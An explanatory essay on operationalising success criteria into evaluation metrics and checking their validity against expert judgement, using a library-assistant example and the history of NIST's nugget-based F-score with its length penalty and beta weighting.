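# Choosing evaluation metrics that match success criteria, and checking them against expert judgement

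## What it means for a metric to match a success criterion

Evaluating an AI system, such as a language model, means finding out how well it does what people want. Evaluators usually start with a success criterion, a statement in words of what must be true of an output for it to serve its purpose, and turn it into a metric, a fixed rule that converts outputs into numbers. This process is called operationalisation. To check whether a metric deserves trust, evaluators compare its scores with expert judgement, the verdicts of people qualified to say whether the same outputs meet the criterion.

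Many question-answering products share the criterion "a short answer that contains all the information needed". Suppose a city library runs an assistant on its website, and a reader asks how to renew a library card. The reader has to come to a branch in person, bring photo identification, pay £5 and do all this before the card expires. A good answer gives those four facts and nothing else. Turning the criterion into a number takes more decisions than one might expect.

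A metric also differs from a target, which is the score that counts as enough. *Define your success criteria*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its language models, marks the criterion "safe outputs" as bad because it is too vague. In the improved version, a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs for toxicity. The metric is the share of outputs flagged, and the target is less than 0.1%, or fewer than ten flags. A developer can tighten the target to five flags, or one, without changing what the filter measures. If the filter misses a politely worded recipe for poison, a stricter target won't help it catch the recipe. The improved version gives a developer something to act on, but the developer still needs to justify treating "not flagged as toxic" as a measure of "safe".

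### Four levels between the words and the number

Political scientists met this problem well before language models existed, because they wanted numbers for things like democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided the way from an idea to a number into four levels. The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematised concept is the particular formulation that a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. Indicators are scoring rules, in other words metrics. Scores are what comes out when someone applies the rules to cases. (Adcock and Collier keep the word "operationalisation" for the step from systematised concept to indicator; in the wider sense, from criterion to metric, it takes in the choice of a definition too.)

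The library's criterion is a background concept, so it is still loose. "Short" might mean few words, quick to read, or no longer than the question deserves. "Needed" might mean needed to get the card renewed, or to trust the answer enough not to phone the desk. People who agree on the wording may have quite different answers in mind, and nobody notices until someone defines the terms.

The library might then settle on a systematised concept: an answer of at most 50 words that states every fact a reader must know to renew the card in one visit. This definition is usable but narrower than the library's original idea. It doesn't require an answer to explain why the fee went up or link to the rules, though some readers would want those things. It also allows false statements, since an answer could give all four facts in 40 words and then wrongly add that the branch opens on Sundays.

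A simple indicator searches the answer for four phrases ("in person", "photo ID", "£5", "before it expires"), gives a quarter of a point for each, and gives zero to anything over 50 words. An answer that tells the reader to bring "a passport or driving licence" loses a quarter of a point, though any librarian would accept it. The indicator also gives zero to a perfect answer of 51 words, the same score as a blank answer.

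Evaluators have better rules than this. Recall is the share of the needed items that an answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer's items that were needed. If four facts are needed and an answer makes five statements, three of which are among those facts, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. The counting is easier once someone has split the needed information into nuggets, which are single facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer. A rubric is a written list of points, often weighted, that someone uses to grade an output. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an output with instructions and returns a grade. Exact matching, the crudest rule in wide use, gives credit only when the output is identical to a stored answer.

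Averaging scores also loses information that a library would want. If the assistant averages 0.75 over 200 questions, it may have left one fact in four out of every answer, or it may have answered 150 questions perfectly and 50 not at all. A sound rule can still produce errors if someone applies it badly, for instance with a script that cuts off the last line of each answer before searching it.

Researchers can also move back up the levels. Adcock and Collier expected them to examine odd scores, then revise the rule and sometimes the definition. In their example, some countries in Central and South America held fairly free elections while the army kept control of whole areas of policy. Definitions of democracy based only on procedures could give these countries high scores. Scholars found that implausible and added the condition that an elected government must have a reasonable degree of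 power to rule. Similarly, the library could add "and states nothing untrue" to its definition after its first false answer about Sunday opening.

The four levels are mainly useful for separating two complaints that sound alike. A librarian who says good answers should link to the rules disputes the definition. One who says the driving-licence answer deserved full marks accepts the definition but disputes the scoring rule, and only this second complaint is evidence against the metric. Adcock and Collier thought disputes over definitions mattered, but they wanted people to have them separately, because a metric checked against several competing meanings at once may pass on one and fail on another.

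Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, applied the scheme to generative AI. They object that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the measuring instrument, with little or no explicit systematisation. In the library's case, a programmer would go straight from the phrase to the keyword search and set the 50-word limit in code without anyone having discussed it. *Position* (2025), a fuller statement of the case, adds that this does more harm now than it used to, because the concepts people want to measure in generative systems are often contested and are more often abstract than those in older machine learning.

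### Validity, reliability and two ways to fail

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the criterion, for a given use. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of the scores, including what people go on to do with them. A claim that a metric is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use. If the library has good evidence that average keyword scores put two assistants in the right order, it may choose a supplier on that basis. The same evidence does not justify sending out a single answer unread because that answer scored 1. Evidence from questions about card renewal also does not automatically apply to questions about rare manuscripts.

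A metric is reliable if it gives the same score each time it measures the same thing. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the standard example of a weighing scale that always reads ten pounds light, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A keyword search is also reliable because it gives a particular answer the same score every time, and people easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. Methodologists disagree on whether scores with a lot of random error can still be valid. Some say they can if they are right on average, while others say validity requires reliability. In practice, an evaluator can reduce random error by averaging over hundreds of answers, but averaging doesn't remove a bias against the words "driving licence".

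Adcock and Collier found thirty-seven adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity". Four of these types of validity describe most of what evaluators do. Content validity concerns whether the metric covers everything in the criterion and nothing else. Criterion validity concerns whether scores correlate with an outside standard that people already accept as a direct measure, such as expert verdicts (here "criterion" means the outside standard, not the success criterion). Convergent validity concerns whether scores agree with those of other metrics for the same thing. Discriminant validity concerns whether scores diverge from those of metrics for something else, such as politeness.

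Psychologists once treated several of these as separate and interchangeable, so a test could qualify by any one of them. Messick argued for treating them all as kinds of evidence for a single judgement, and the library example shows why. The library's keyword search might agree very closely with a second keyword search, but that convergent evidence would be almost worthless because both searches use the same four phrases.

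Messick also described two ways scores go wrong, and most of the faults experts find in metrics are one or the other. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out part of the "construct", the psychologists' word for the thing to be measured. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary with something outside the construct. Adcock and Collier give a clear example of each from research on democracy. Several prominent scholars counted universal suffrage as part of democracy but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote. When the sociologist Pamela Paxton built an indicator that included women, the findings changed substantially. Another well-known indicator measured political competition by the share of votes won by all parties except the largest, and critics objected that this also reflected the structure of the party system, which is a separate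 matter.

The library's rule fails in both ways. It underrepresents the criterion because it checks whether a phrase occurs, not whether the answer asserts it, so "you no longer need photo ID" earns a quarter of a point. It also adds irrelevant variance because the score depends on vocabulary, which the definition does not mention. Messick split such irrelevant influences into difficulty and easiness. Here, an assistant that paraphrases well scores too low, and one that copies sentences from the web page where the evaluator found the four phrases scores too high. He thought that every assessment had both underrepresentation and irrelevant variance, so the evaluator needs to find out how large they are.

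People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader ability that an American council of mathematics teachers had set as a standard. To settle such a case, the evaluator has to go back to the systematised concept and check whether it includes the disputed quality, because examining the scores can't resolve the question.

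### Operationalism, and what the expert test assumes

The discussion so far assumes that "complete" means something apart from how anyone measures it. A respectable tradition denies this. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), it is no surprise that he came to worry about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. In 1927 he wrote of concepts in general that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". In his view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light were strictly two concepts and ought to have two names.

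On this view, an answer's completeness is nothing more than its keyword score, so the score cannot be wrong. An expert who reads the driving-licence answer and calls it complete has carried out a different operation and given the result the same name, which does not show an error in the metric. The philosopher Donald Gillies concluded that under the most extreme form of operationalism, where the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid as a matter of convention or even tautology, and there is no point in asking whether it is valid.

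Few people now defend the extreme form, and Bridgman himself soon backed away from it, admitting by 1938 that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with too many concepts, one for every instrument. In evaluation, every revision of a scoring script would define a new kind of completeness, and no revision could be called an improvement. Bridgman was, however, willing to let two operations share a name if they gave the same numbers wherever both could be applied. Otherwise, he warned, people switch between meanings without noticing. Even a strict operationalist therefore has a reason to compare a metric with expert judgement. Close agreement would give a practical reason to call both results "completeness", though it would not show that the metric is right.

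Rejecting operationalism leaves open what a concept is beyond the way it is measured. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sets out three answers. Denny Borsboom holds that a measurement is valid only if the thing measured exists and causes the scores to vary. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations, and that researchers test a measure by checking those relations. Messick and, after him, Michael Kane ask whether evidence and assumptions justify the inferences people draw from scores. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and because Messick and Kane's account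 does little to clarify what "reasoning" is.

That argument has less force for the library. Anyone who reads an answer can check whether it contains the fee, and Kane himself thought that webs of theory were typically needed for theoretical constructs rather than observable attributes. In this respect, a success criterion about outputs is easier to measure than a capability. The problem arises when someone takes a high score on library questions as proof that the model "understands" what readers need.

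The expert test thus depends on assumptions that an operationalist would refuse. The criterion must have a meaning that goes beyond the metric, and the experts must have some hold on it that does not come from the metric. Librarians whom the evaluators had trained to tick the four phrases would agree with the keyword search almost perfectly and prove nothing. The experts must also be judging by the same systematised concept that the metric is meant to capture, or their disagreement with it will be about the definition. (They have to agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard, too, which nobody can take for granted.)

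It is better to treat expert judgement as strong evidence of whether an answer meets the criterion, and to state the criterion itself in words that people can debate. If we defined a complete answer as whatever the experts pass, the experts could never be wrong, and a panel that overlooked the £5 fee would have changed what completeness means.

### How often anyone checks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 experts. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The benchmark articles came from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, which only partly answers the complaint by Wallach and colleagues about skipped systematisation. Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned contested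 notions such as harmlessness, and Adcock and Collier had already warned that a one-sentence definition is not a worked-out concept.

Exact matching appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. It suits an arithmetic problem with one right number but would be unsuitable for the library. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a special format, so a correct answer could lose the mark because of its format, which is an example of Messick's irrelevant difficulty. Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity in 53.4% of the articles, but they counted even cases where the authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement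 averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

Since then LLM judges have spread quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details of evaluation practice from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, and checked samples of the results by hand. Under 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023. By 2025 the share was 46%, overtaking human evaluation, which 43% of papers used. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge's assessments with human ones, roughly a third of those that used a judge. Over the whole period from 2020, 254 of the 679 papers with a judge (37.4%) made this comparison.

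The cost of collecting human ratings does not fully explain the gap, because another 179 papers had already collected ratings from both an LLM judge and people but reported no comparison between them. In 76.3% of these papers, the judge and the people had rated at least one criterion in common.

In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only 21% to 36% of metric mentions stated what the metric was supposed to measure, and that 6% of the papers did so for every metric they used. Without such a statement, it is unclear what a comparison with experts would test. The choice of criterion also matters. In the papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, judges correlated moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. A library that had checked its judge on overall quality would have learned little about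 whether the judge detects a missing fee.

Social scientists, who developed the theory of validity, do somewhat better, but their checks are often limited. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure a social concept, covering 50 measurement tasks. The researchers compared the model's results with human data in 30 tasks and reported no validation in 8. In 28 of the other 42, they tested only one aspect of validity, most often agreement with an existing measure. When that measure came from an off-the-shelf program rather than a person, they had usually not checked that the program worked on their material.

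The jump from background concept to instrument also occurs in these papers. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave the model the concept as one word or a short phrase. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive", so the model had to supply the systematised concept. Desai and colleagues also found human comparisons that were too small to be strong evidence, including one that covered 50 posts out of 68,000.

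## A worked case: scoring a short answer that contains everything needed

The library's keyword search looks for four phrases rather than the four facts the librarians care about. In the early 2000s, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had almost the same criterion and built a metric that counts facts. Ellen Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003) describes the metric and compares it with human ratings of the same answers. The answers were to definition questions such as "What is mold?" or "Who is Colin Powell?", and a good one gave the main facts about its subject and little else.

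### Turning an answer into a list of facts

The work was a pilot for a US defence research programme. Six contractors submitted eight runs, which Voorhees labelled A to H. A run is one system's answers to all 25 questions. For each question, the system returned a list of text fragments with the most important first. There was no limit on length, but the contractors knew that irrelevant material would lower their scores. NIST's assessors had written the questions, along with their own definition for each. The assessor who wrote a question and one colleague independently judged every answer to it.

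Each assessor first rated the answers for content and organisation, both from 0 to 10, and these ratings are the expert judgement in this case. A high content mark meant that the answer contained most of what it should and little that was misleading. A high organisation mark meant that the important facts came early and little or no material was irrelevant. NIST combined the two marks into one, giving content much more weight.

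The assessor then read all the systems' answers and the question author's definition and wrote a list of nuggets. The assessor marked some as vital, meaning that a good definition must contain them. Later evaluators call the others "okay" nuggets, which are welcome but not essential. Finally, the assessor marked the nuggets each answer contained, counting a repeated nugget once. Voorhees explained in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that only the meaning has to match. An assessor could therefore accept "a passport or driving licence" as photo ID.

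Her example is "Who is Christopher Reeve?", about the American film actor who was paralysed in a riding accident. The assessor listed three vital nuggets (actor, accident, treatment or therapy) and three okay ones (his campaigning on spinal cord injury, his autobiography and his campaigning for human embryo research). One system returned five fragments. Three covered his acting, his fall from the horse and his becoming "a spokesman for the cause". The other two, "the name attraction" and a phrase about a television remake of *Rear Window*, matched nothing on the list. The assessor therefore credited the answer with one okay nugget and two of the three vital ones, since it didn't mention therapy.

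### Why length stands in for precision

Based on these marks, the answer contains two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall is 2/3. But recall can't be the whole score, because a system could score perfectly by returning the entire document collection for every question, just as a library assistant could by pasting in the complete membership rules every time.

Precision would normally prevent this, but it requires a count of every fact in the answer, needed or not. In a trial before the pilot, assessors tried to list them all and found it unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of the fragment about *Rear Window*, in which a reader might count one fact (Reeve stars in a film) or several (ABC has a remake, it is on this Sunday, Reeve is the star, an earlier film existed). Counting fragments didn't work either, since many contained several nuggets and others none.

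As a substitute, Voorhees used length, which she borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. She reasoned that people would prefer the shorter of two definitions that contain the same facts. A program can count characters with perfect reliability, but length measures irrelevance only indirectly. It does not distinguish false sentences from true ones, and Voorhees called it crude.

Language models can now do some of the splitting that the assessors could not do. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) mentions FactScore, a method that reports the percentage of atomic facts in a machine-written biography that are supported. This supplies the count that precision requires. However, a biography full of true trivia would still score well, because FactScore measures whether facts are supported, not whether they are needed.

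### The formulas

The recall part of the score, R, uses vital nuggets only:

R = vital nuggets found ÷ vital nuggets listed

Every nugget found, vital or okay, earns the answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets found + okay nuggets found)

The precision part, P, is 1 if the answer is no longer than its allowance. For a longer answer,

P = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

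This is the same as the allowance divided by the length, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a P of 1/2. The F-score then combines the two parts:

F = (β² + 1)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

An okay nugget doesn't change R, but it increases the length allowance to make room for its own text. Voorhees wanted this because she thought a system should neither gain nor lose by including one.

The F-score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low when either is very low. The number β sets the weights, which are equal at β = 1. NIST used β = 5, which Voorhees described as making recall five times as important as precision, but the formula squares β, so recall gets 25 times the weight of precision.

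The Reeve answer found three nuggets, so its allowance is 300 characters. It has only about 170, so P = 1. With R = 2/3 and β = 5,

F = (26 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (25 × 1 + 2/3) = 0.675

The two useless fragments did not lower the score, because they fitted into the allowance. The library's false sentence about Sunday opening would not lower it either if it fitted, so a metric of this kind needs a separate check for false statements.

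### What β decides

Suppose another system answered the Reeve question in 1,000 characters, with all three vital nuggets and no okay ones. The answer's R is 1, its allowance is 300, and its P is 0.3. Whether it scores higher than the short answer depends on β.

| β | Short answer (170 characters, two of three vital nuggets) | Long answer (1,000 characters, all three) | Length at which a complete answer only ties with the short one |
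|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 450 characters |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 900 characters |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1,650 characters |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.918 | 4,050 characters |

The ranking of the two answers flips near β = 2.16. The answers and the assessor's marks are the same in every row, but β changes how much extra reading a missing fact is worth. The last column shows this as the length at which a complete answer ties with the shorter one, which in this example is 150 × (β² + 2) characters. At β = 5, a complete answer could run to 4,050 characters, or around 800 words, before it scored no better than the 170-character answer that leaves out therapy.

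Voorhees admitted that the value of 5 was arbitrary. She chose a high value because the ratings had also put most of the weight on content, and because a measure as crude as length shouldn't count for much.

The library could instead derive β from its staff's judgement. Its question has four vital facts, so a complete answer has an allowance of 400 characters. The evaluator asks the librarians how long a complete answer would have to be for a brief one with one fact missing to be equally good. If they settle on 800 characters, about 160 words, the formula gives β² = 3 and β ≈ 1.7. If the library copied β = 5 from NIST, the two answers would tie when the complete one reached about 3,700 characters, which no librarian would accept as a reply about renewing a card.

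The library also has to choose the length allowance. At 100 characters per fact, its answer could run to about 80 words without penalty, though its own definition stops at 50. An allowance of about 60 characters per fact would be closer to that definition. If the librarians say that no saving in length makes up for a missing fee, raising β won't meet that requirement, and the library needs a score that rejects any answer without the fee.

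### Checking β against the assessors' ratings

Voorhees had the ratings from the start of the assessment, so she could see which values of β ranked the eight runs in an order the assessors would agree with. The table lists the runs in each ranking from best to worst.

| Basis of the ranking | Order of the runs |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the question's author | F A D E B G C H |
| Ratings by the other assessor | F A E G D B H C |
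| F-score at β = 5, author's nuggets | F A D G E B C H |
| F-score at β = 5, other assessor's nuggets | F A G D E B C H |
| F-score at a lower β, author's nuggets | G F D A E C H B |
| F-score at β lower still, author's nuggets | G D F A E C H B |

Both assessors ranked run F first, run A second, and runs C and H in the last two places. They disagreed about the order of the rest, so Voorhees required the metric to match only those placings. The metric matches them at β = 5 with either assessor's nuggets. At the lower values of β, it ranks run G first, though the assessors had placed it sixth and fourth. G's answers averaged 165 characters, against 936 for run F. Run B, which had the longest answers at 1,237 characters, falls to last place, behind runs C and H, which both assessors had ranked below it.

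The eight runs form 28 pairs. Compared with the author's ratings, the β = 5 ranking from the author's nuggets reverses two pairs, while the rankings at lower β reverse eight and nine. The two assessors' ratings differ on four pairs. So at β = 5 the metric is about as close to an assessor as another assessor is, but at the lower values it is much further away.

Inspecting the formula would not have revealed this, because weighing recall and precision equally looks reasonable, and the Reeve example alone gives no reason to object. All three rankings from the author's nuggets use the same matches and lengths, so the fault must lie in how heavily the score counts length. A comparison with experts can therefore show that a particular parameter is wrong, even when the rest of the metric is sound.

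The comparison is much weaker evidence that 5 is the right value for β. It covered only eight runs, four of which had firm placings. Voorhees also chose β partly to match the ratings' emphasis on content, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. Brevity affected the ratings only through the organisation mark. The assessors did not all interpret that mark the same way, and it tended to rise and fall with the content mark. If NIST had asked them for a separate mark for length and given it equal weight, run G might have deserved its first place.

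The same people also produced both the ratings and the nuggets. An assessor who thought therapy central to Reeve's story could rate answers higher for mentioning it and then list it as vital. Comparing one assessor's nugget scores in the table with the other's ratings partly tests for this. The author's nugget scores reverse the order of four of the 28 pairs of answers in the other assessor's ratings, and the other assessor's nugget scores reverse three in the author's. When each assessor's nugget scores are compared with their own ratings, the figures are two and three. Personal opinion therefore seems to explain only a little of the agreement, although both assessors worked from the same written definition and had read the same answers.

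Chance is harder to rule out. Voorhees analysed a later contest with 50 definition questions and reported that two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. The pilot had half as many questions, and run F led run A by 0.082 on the author's nuggets and 0.070 on the other assessor's.

### What happened when someone wrote longer answers

NIST used the method, with β still at 5, in its 2003 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on a common task. The company BBN won the definition questions with a score of 0.555. Shortly after the deadline, it submitted a deliberately simple run as a baseline for all the groups. As Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe in *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, this run mostly copied sentences that mentioned the subject. It skipped any sentence in which over 70% of the words had already appeared, and it stopped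 once the answer passed 4,000 characters.

The baseline scored 0.49 and beat every run in the contest except BBN's own three. Xu and colleagues suggested that the field might be so immature that elaborate systems were hardly better than copying, or that an F-score with β = 5 might favour recall so heavily that long answers had "fooled" it. They had picked the high cut-off because the score favoured recall. Nugget scores can't show which explanation is right. Overall ratings like those in the pilot might have, because an assessor who had just read 4,000 characters of copied sentences could have given the answer a low rating.

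The arithmetic supports the second explanation. In the Reeve example, a complete answer could reach 4,050 characters before it stopped scoring higher than a short answer that missed one fact. Xu and colleagues also calculated that perfect precision alone on every question would raise their winning run's score from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall alone would raise it to 0.797, so a team that wanted a higher score had little reason to spend time shortening its answers.

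Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), whose system ranked below BBN's, made a similar complaint in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*. Their answers averaged 620 characters and scored 0.309, while BBN's winning answers averaged 2,059 characters. Like Voorhees, they called the β value of 5 arbitrary. According to Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, NIST cut β to 3 for 2004 because 5 proved to favour recall too heavily.

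The pilot could not have revealed this, because its wordiest run averaged 1,237 characters and the assessors never rated anything like BBN's baseline. The pilot included very short answers, so the assessors' ratings ruled out values of β that were too low. Ruling out values that were too high would have required very long answers. An evaluator who wants to use experts to set a length penalty should therefore have them rate some extremely long answers, even if no current system produces them.

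### Vital, okay, or somewhere between

The F-score also depends on the distinction between vital and okay nuggets, which critics found hard to defend. Hildebrandt and colleagues gave the example of the question "What is Bausch & Lomb?". The assessor had marked as vital that the company was the world's largest in eye care, had about 12,000 employees, operated in 50 countries and had revenue of about $1.8 billion a year. Its location in Rochester, New York, was marked only okay. They thought the headquarters mattered more than the 50 countries, and they saw no rule by which a system could learn to tell vital nuggets from okay ones. They also pointed out that an answer with every okay nugget and no vital one scores zero, although a reader might find it useful.

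Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median run scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. This was partly because some questions had very few vital nuggets. The question about the F-16 fighter aircraft had only one, that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so any answer without that date scored zero. The score on such a question cannot distinguish a decent answer from a hopeless one, and luck or a single mistake by an assessor can decide it.

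Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy was to let several people vote. They kept the original nugget lists and asked nine more assessors to label each nugget vital or okay. With the original label, that made ten votes per nugget. A nugget's weight is the number of vital votes it received divided by the highest number that any nugget on the same question received, so the most popular nugget always has a weight of 1. Recall becomes

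R = total weight of nuggets found ÷ total weight of all nuggets listed

The allowance and P stay as they were, and so does the formula for F.

The example is AARP, the American organisation for older people. The original assessor called four nuggets vital. "Largest seniors organization" has a weight of 1.0, and the other three have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The five okay nuggets have weights from 0.2 down to 0, and all nine weights add up to 3.9. Suppose an answer says only that volunteers do most of AARP's work (0.2) and that AARP spends heavily on research and education (0.1). Its recall was 0 when only vital nuggets counted, and with the weights it is 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or 0.08. Recall for an answer with only the four vital nuggets drops from 1 to 3.4 ÷ 3.9, or 0.87.

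With enough voters, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17 in 2003, 23 in 2004 and 27 in 2005. The weighted score also ranked the runs more like individual assessors would have. Lin and Demner-Fushman measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 for random ones. When they compared rankings from the official labels with those from each new assessor's labels, τ averaged 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year. With the ten-vote weights in place of the official labels, it averaged 0.93 to 0.94. Some of that gain is automatic, since every assessor had supplied one of the ten votes. Adding a second voter brought most of the improvement in τ, but the number of zeros kept falling until there were about five voters, which is the number they recommended.

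NIST tried the weights alongside the official score in 2006. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, compared the two scores on 59 runs, which form 1,711 pairs. With the single assessor's labels, 557 pairs differed by more than chance would explain, and with the weights 617 did. The extra votes took each assessor a couple of hours. The two scores had a correlation of 0.987 when averaged over all questions, but 0.870 on individual questions, so the choice of score matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is good.

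The trial also showed that an assessor's labels could change. The original assessor labelled the nuggets again at a different time, without being asked to think hard about each one. On a question about Prince Edward's wedding, the assessor labelled the couple's long courtship "vital" on one occasion and "okay" on the other.

Dang and Lin saw a drawback in their method. The weights describe a "mythical average user", whereas one assessor's labels are a real person's opinion. People who build search systems have long accepted that users want different things and that a good system has to accommodate them. So Dang and Lin also computed the ordinary F-score separately with each assessor's labels and averaged the scores. The results were almost identical to those from the weights. The average is easier to explain, because it estimates how well an answer would satisfy a typical member of the panel.

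For the library, voting would change the definition as well as the scoring rule. "All the information needed" would mean the information that most staff think is needed, weighted by how many think so. If seven librarians in ten call the £5 fee vital, leaving it out lowers the score less than leaving out the photo ID that all ten insist on. That may be sensible for a question with many facts of varying importance. It seems wrong for card renewal, because a reader who arrives without £5 goes home without a renewed card, whatever the vote was. The library would do better to have its staff discuss the disputed fact and then settle the list.

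### A cap in place of a penalty

Two decades later, NIST returned to nuggets for TREC 2024, in a task where language models wrote full answers from passages they had retrieved. The queries came from the logs of the Bing search engine, for example "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Answers could be at most 400 words long. Pradeep and colleagues, who helped run the evaluation, describe its scoring. The main score was vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports, and it did not use the allowance, P or β.

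An assessor labels each nugget as support, partial support or no support. A language model can now do this matching, as well as list the nuggets. Partial support counts as nothing in the main score. Pradeep and colleagues show five sample nuggets for the query about African rulers, which a language model listed and matched against one answer. Four were vital. The answer fully supported two of those, partly supported the one about exchanging slaves for firearms, and missed the one about wars fought to capture more slaves. If those five had been the whole list, the score would have been 2/4, the same as if the answer had never mentioned firearms.

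Removing the length term is equivalent to making β very large, because the F-score approaches R as β grows. On its own, this change would again let a system score well by returning the whole collection. Only the cap prevents that, so the task's rules, rather than the score, now enforce brevity.

Two answers under the cap with the same vital nuggets therefore tie, even if one has 90 words and the other has 390, though a reader may much prefer the shorter one. A developer who wants a high score also has reason to fill the space, since another sentence might add a vital nugget and can't lower the score. Four hundred words come to roughly 2,000 characters without spaces, about the length of the BBN answers that Hildebrandt and colleagues had complained about. Pradeep and colleagues state that their scores cover recall and leave out other qualities, such as fluency and whether the citations support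 the text. They don't claim that the score measures whether an answer is both short and complete.

The vital label matters more in this design because okay nuggets no longer affect the main score, even through an allowance. Models labelled a larger share of nuggets vital than people did. On one set of 36 queries, assessors who edited a model's draft list labelled 61% of the nuggets vital, while the fully automatic version labelled 66% of its own nuggets vital. On another 20 queries, assessors who wrote their lists from scratch labelled 59% vital, and the automatic version labelled 70%. Good lists also take a long time to make. An assessor needed about two and a half hours per query to write one from scratch, and about an hour to edit a draft.

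The library's original 50-word limit is also a cap, and a harsh one. A cap makes sense where space is limited, as in a text message or a box on a screen, and it avoids having to agree on β. A web page has no such cutoff, and each extra sentence makes the reader slightly less likely to notice the fee. A penalty that grows with length describes that better, provided the library has asked its staff how steep the penalty should be.

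## Choosing the form of the score and testing it before experts are asked

The choice between a cap and a penalty depends on what the library's staff mean by "short", and other words in a criterion require similar choices. The library has to decide whether to mark answers pass/fail or grade them, whether a strong point can make up for a weak one, whether to look at typical answers or the worst ones, and how to tell that a fact is present. The criterion's wording often settles these questions. The evaluator can then write a few deliberately good and bad answers and see how they score, which takes an afternoon and doesn't require a panel of experts.

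### Pass or fail, or a grade

An answer either meets criteria such as "under 50 words" and "includes the fee" or it doesn't, so a pass/fail score loses no information. Criteria such as "clear" and "brief" need a scale because an answer can meet them to different degrees.

Pass/fail scores don't show how close a failed answer came to passing. Two assistants may each fail nine questions in ten and get the same pass rate, even though one tends to leave out a single fact and the other answers off topic. Grades can record that difference, and they are also the natural choice when nobody knows the best possible output. *FrontierCS*, a collection of 240 expert-designed computing problems, includes tasks such as packing shapes into the smallest possible space. Many programs can produce a valid packing, but some produce much better ones, so an automatic checker scores the quality of each solution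 and gives credit for partial progress.

With a scale, the evaluator also has to decide how bad each error is. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two algorithms that grade disease severity in three patients. One rates a patient's disease as far milder than it is, while the other comes much closer. Both have the same accuracy, which is the share of exactly correct grades. A metric called expected cost distinguishes them because the evaluator assigns a penalty to each kind of error beforehand and averages the penalties over all cases. The library might assign a penalty of 1 to an answer that makes a reader phone the desk and 10 to one that sends a reader across town without identification.

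### Sums and blocking conditions

Most applications need evaluation along several criteria, as Anthropic's guide for developers points out. Evaluators often add up the grades, which lets strengths offset faults. That suits a criterion such as "a good general introduction to the town's history", where a lively account of the market can make up for a missing date. It doesn't suit "contains all the information needed", because an answer that omits one of four facts fails however well it presents the other three. "All" sets a blocking condition, one that an output must meet before anything else counts. "Must", "never" and "without" usually signal blocking conditions too.

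Suppose the library gives 20 points for each of its four facts and 20 for brevity. A brief answer that omits the fee gets 80, and so does a rambling answer with all four facts. If completeness is a blocking condition, the brief answer gets 0 and the rambling one still gets 80. No value of β makes the F-measure enforce this condition, because a complete answer that is long enough always scores below a short one that omits a fact.

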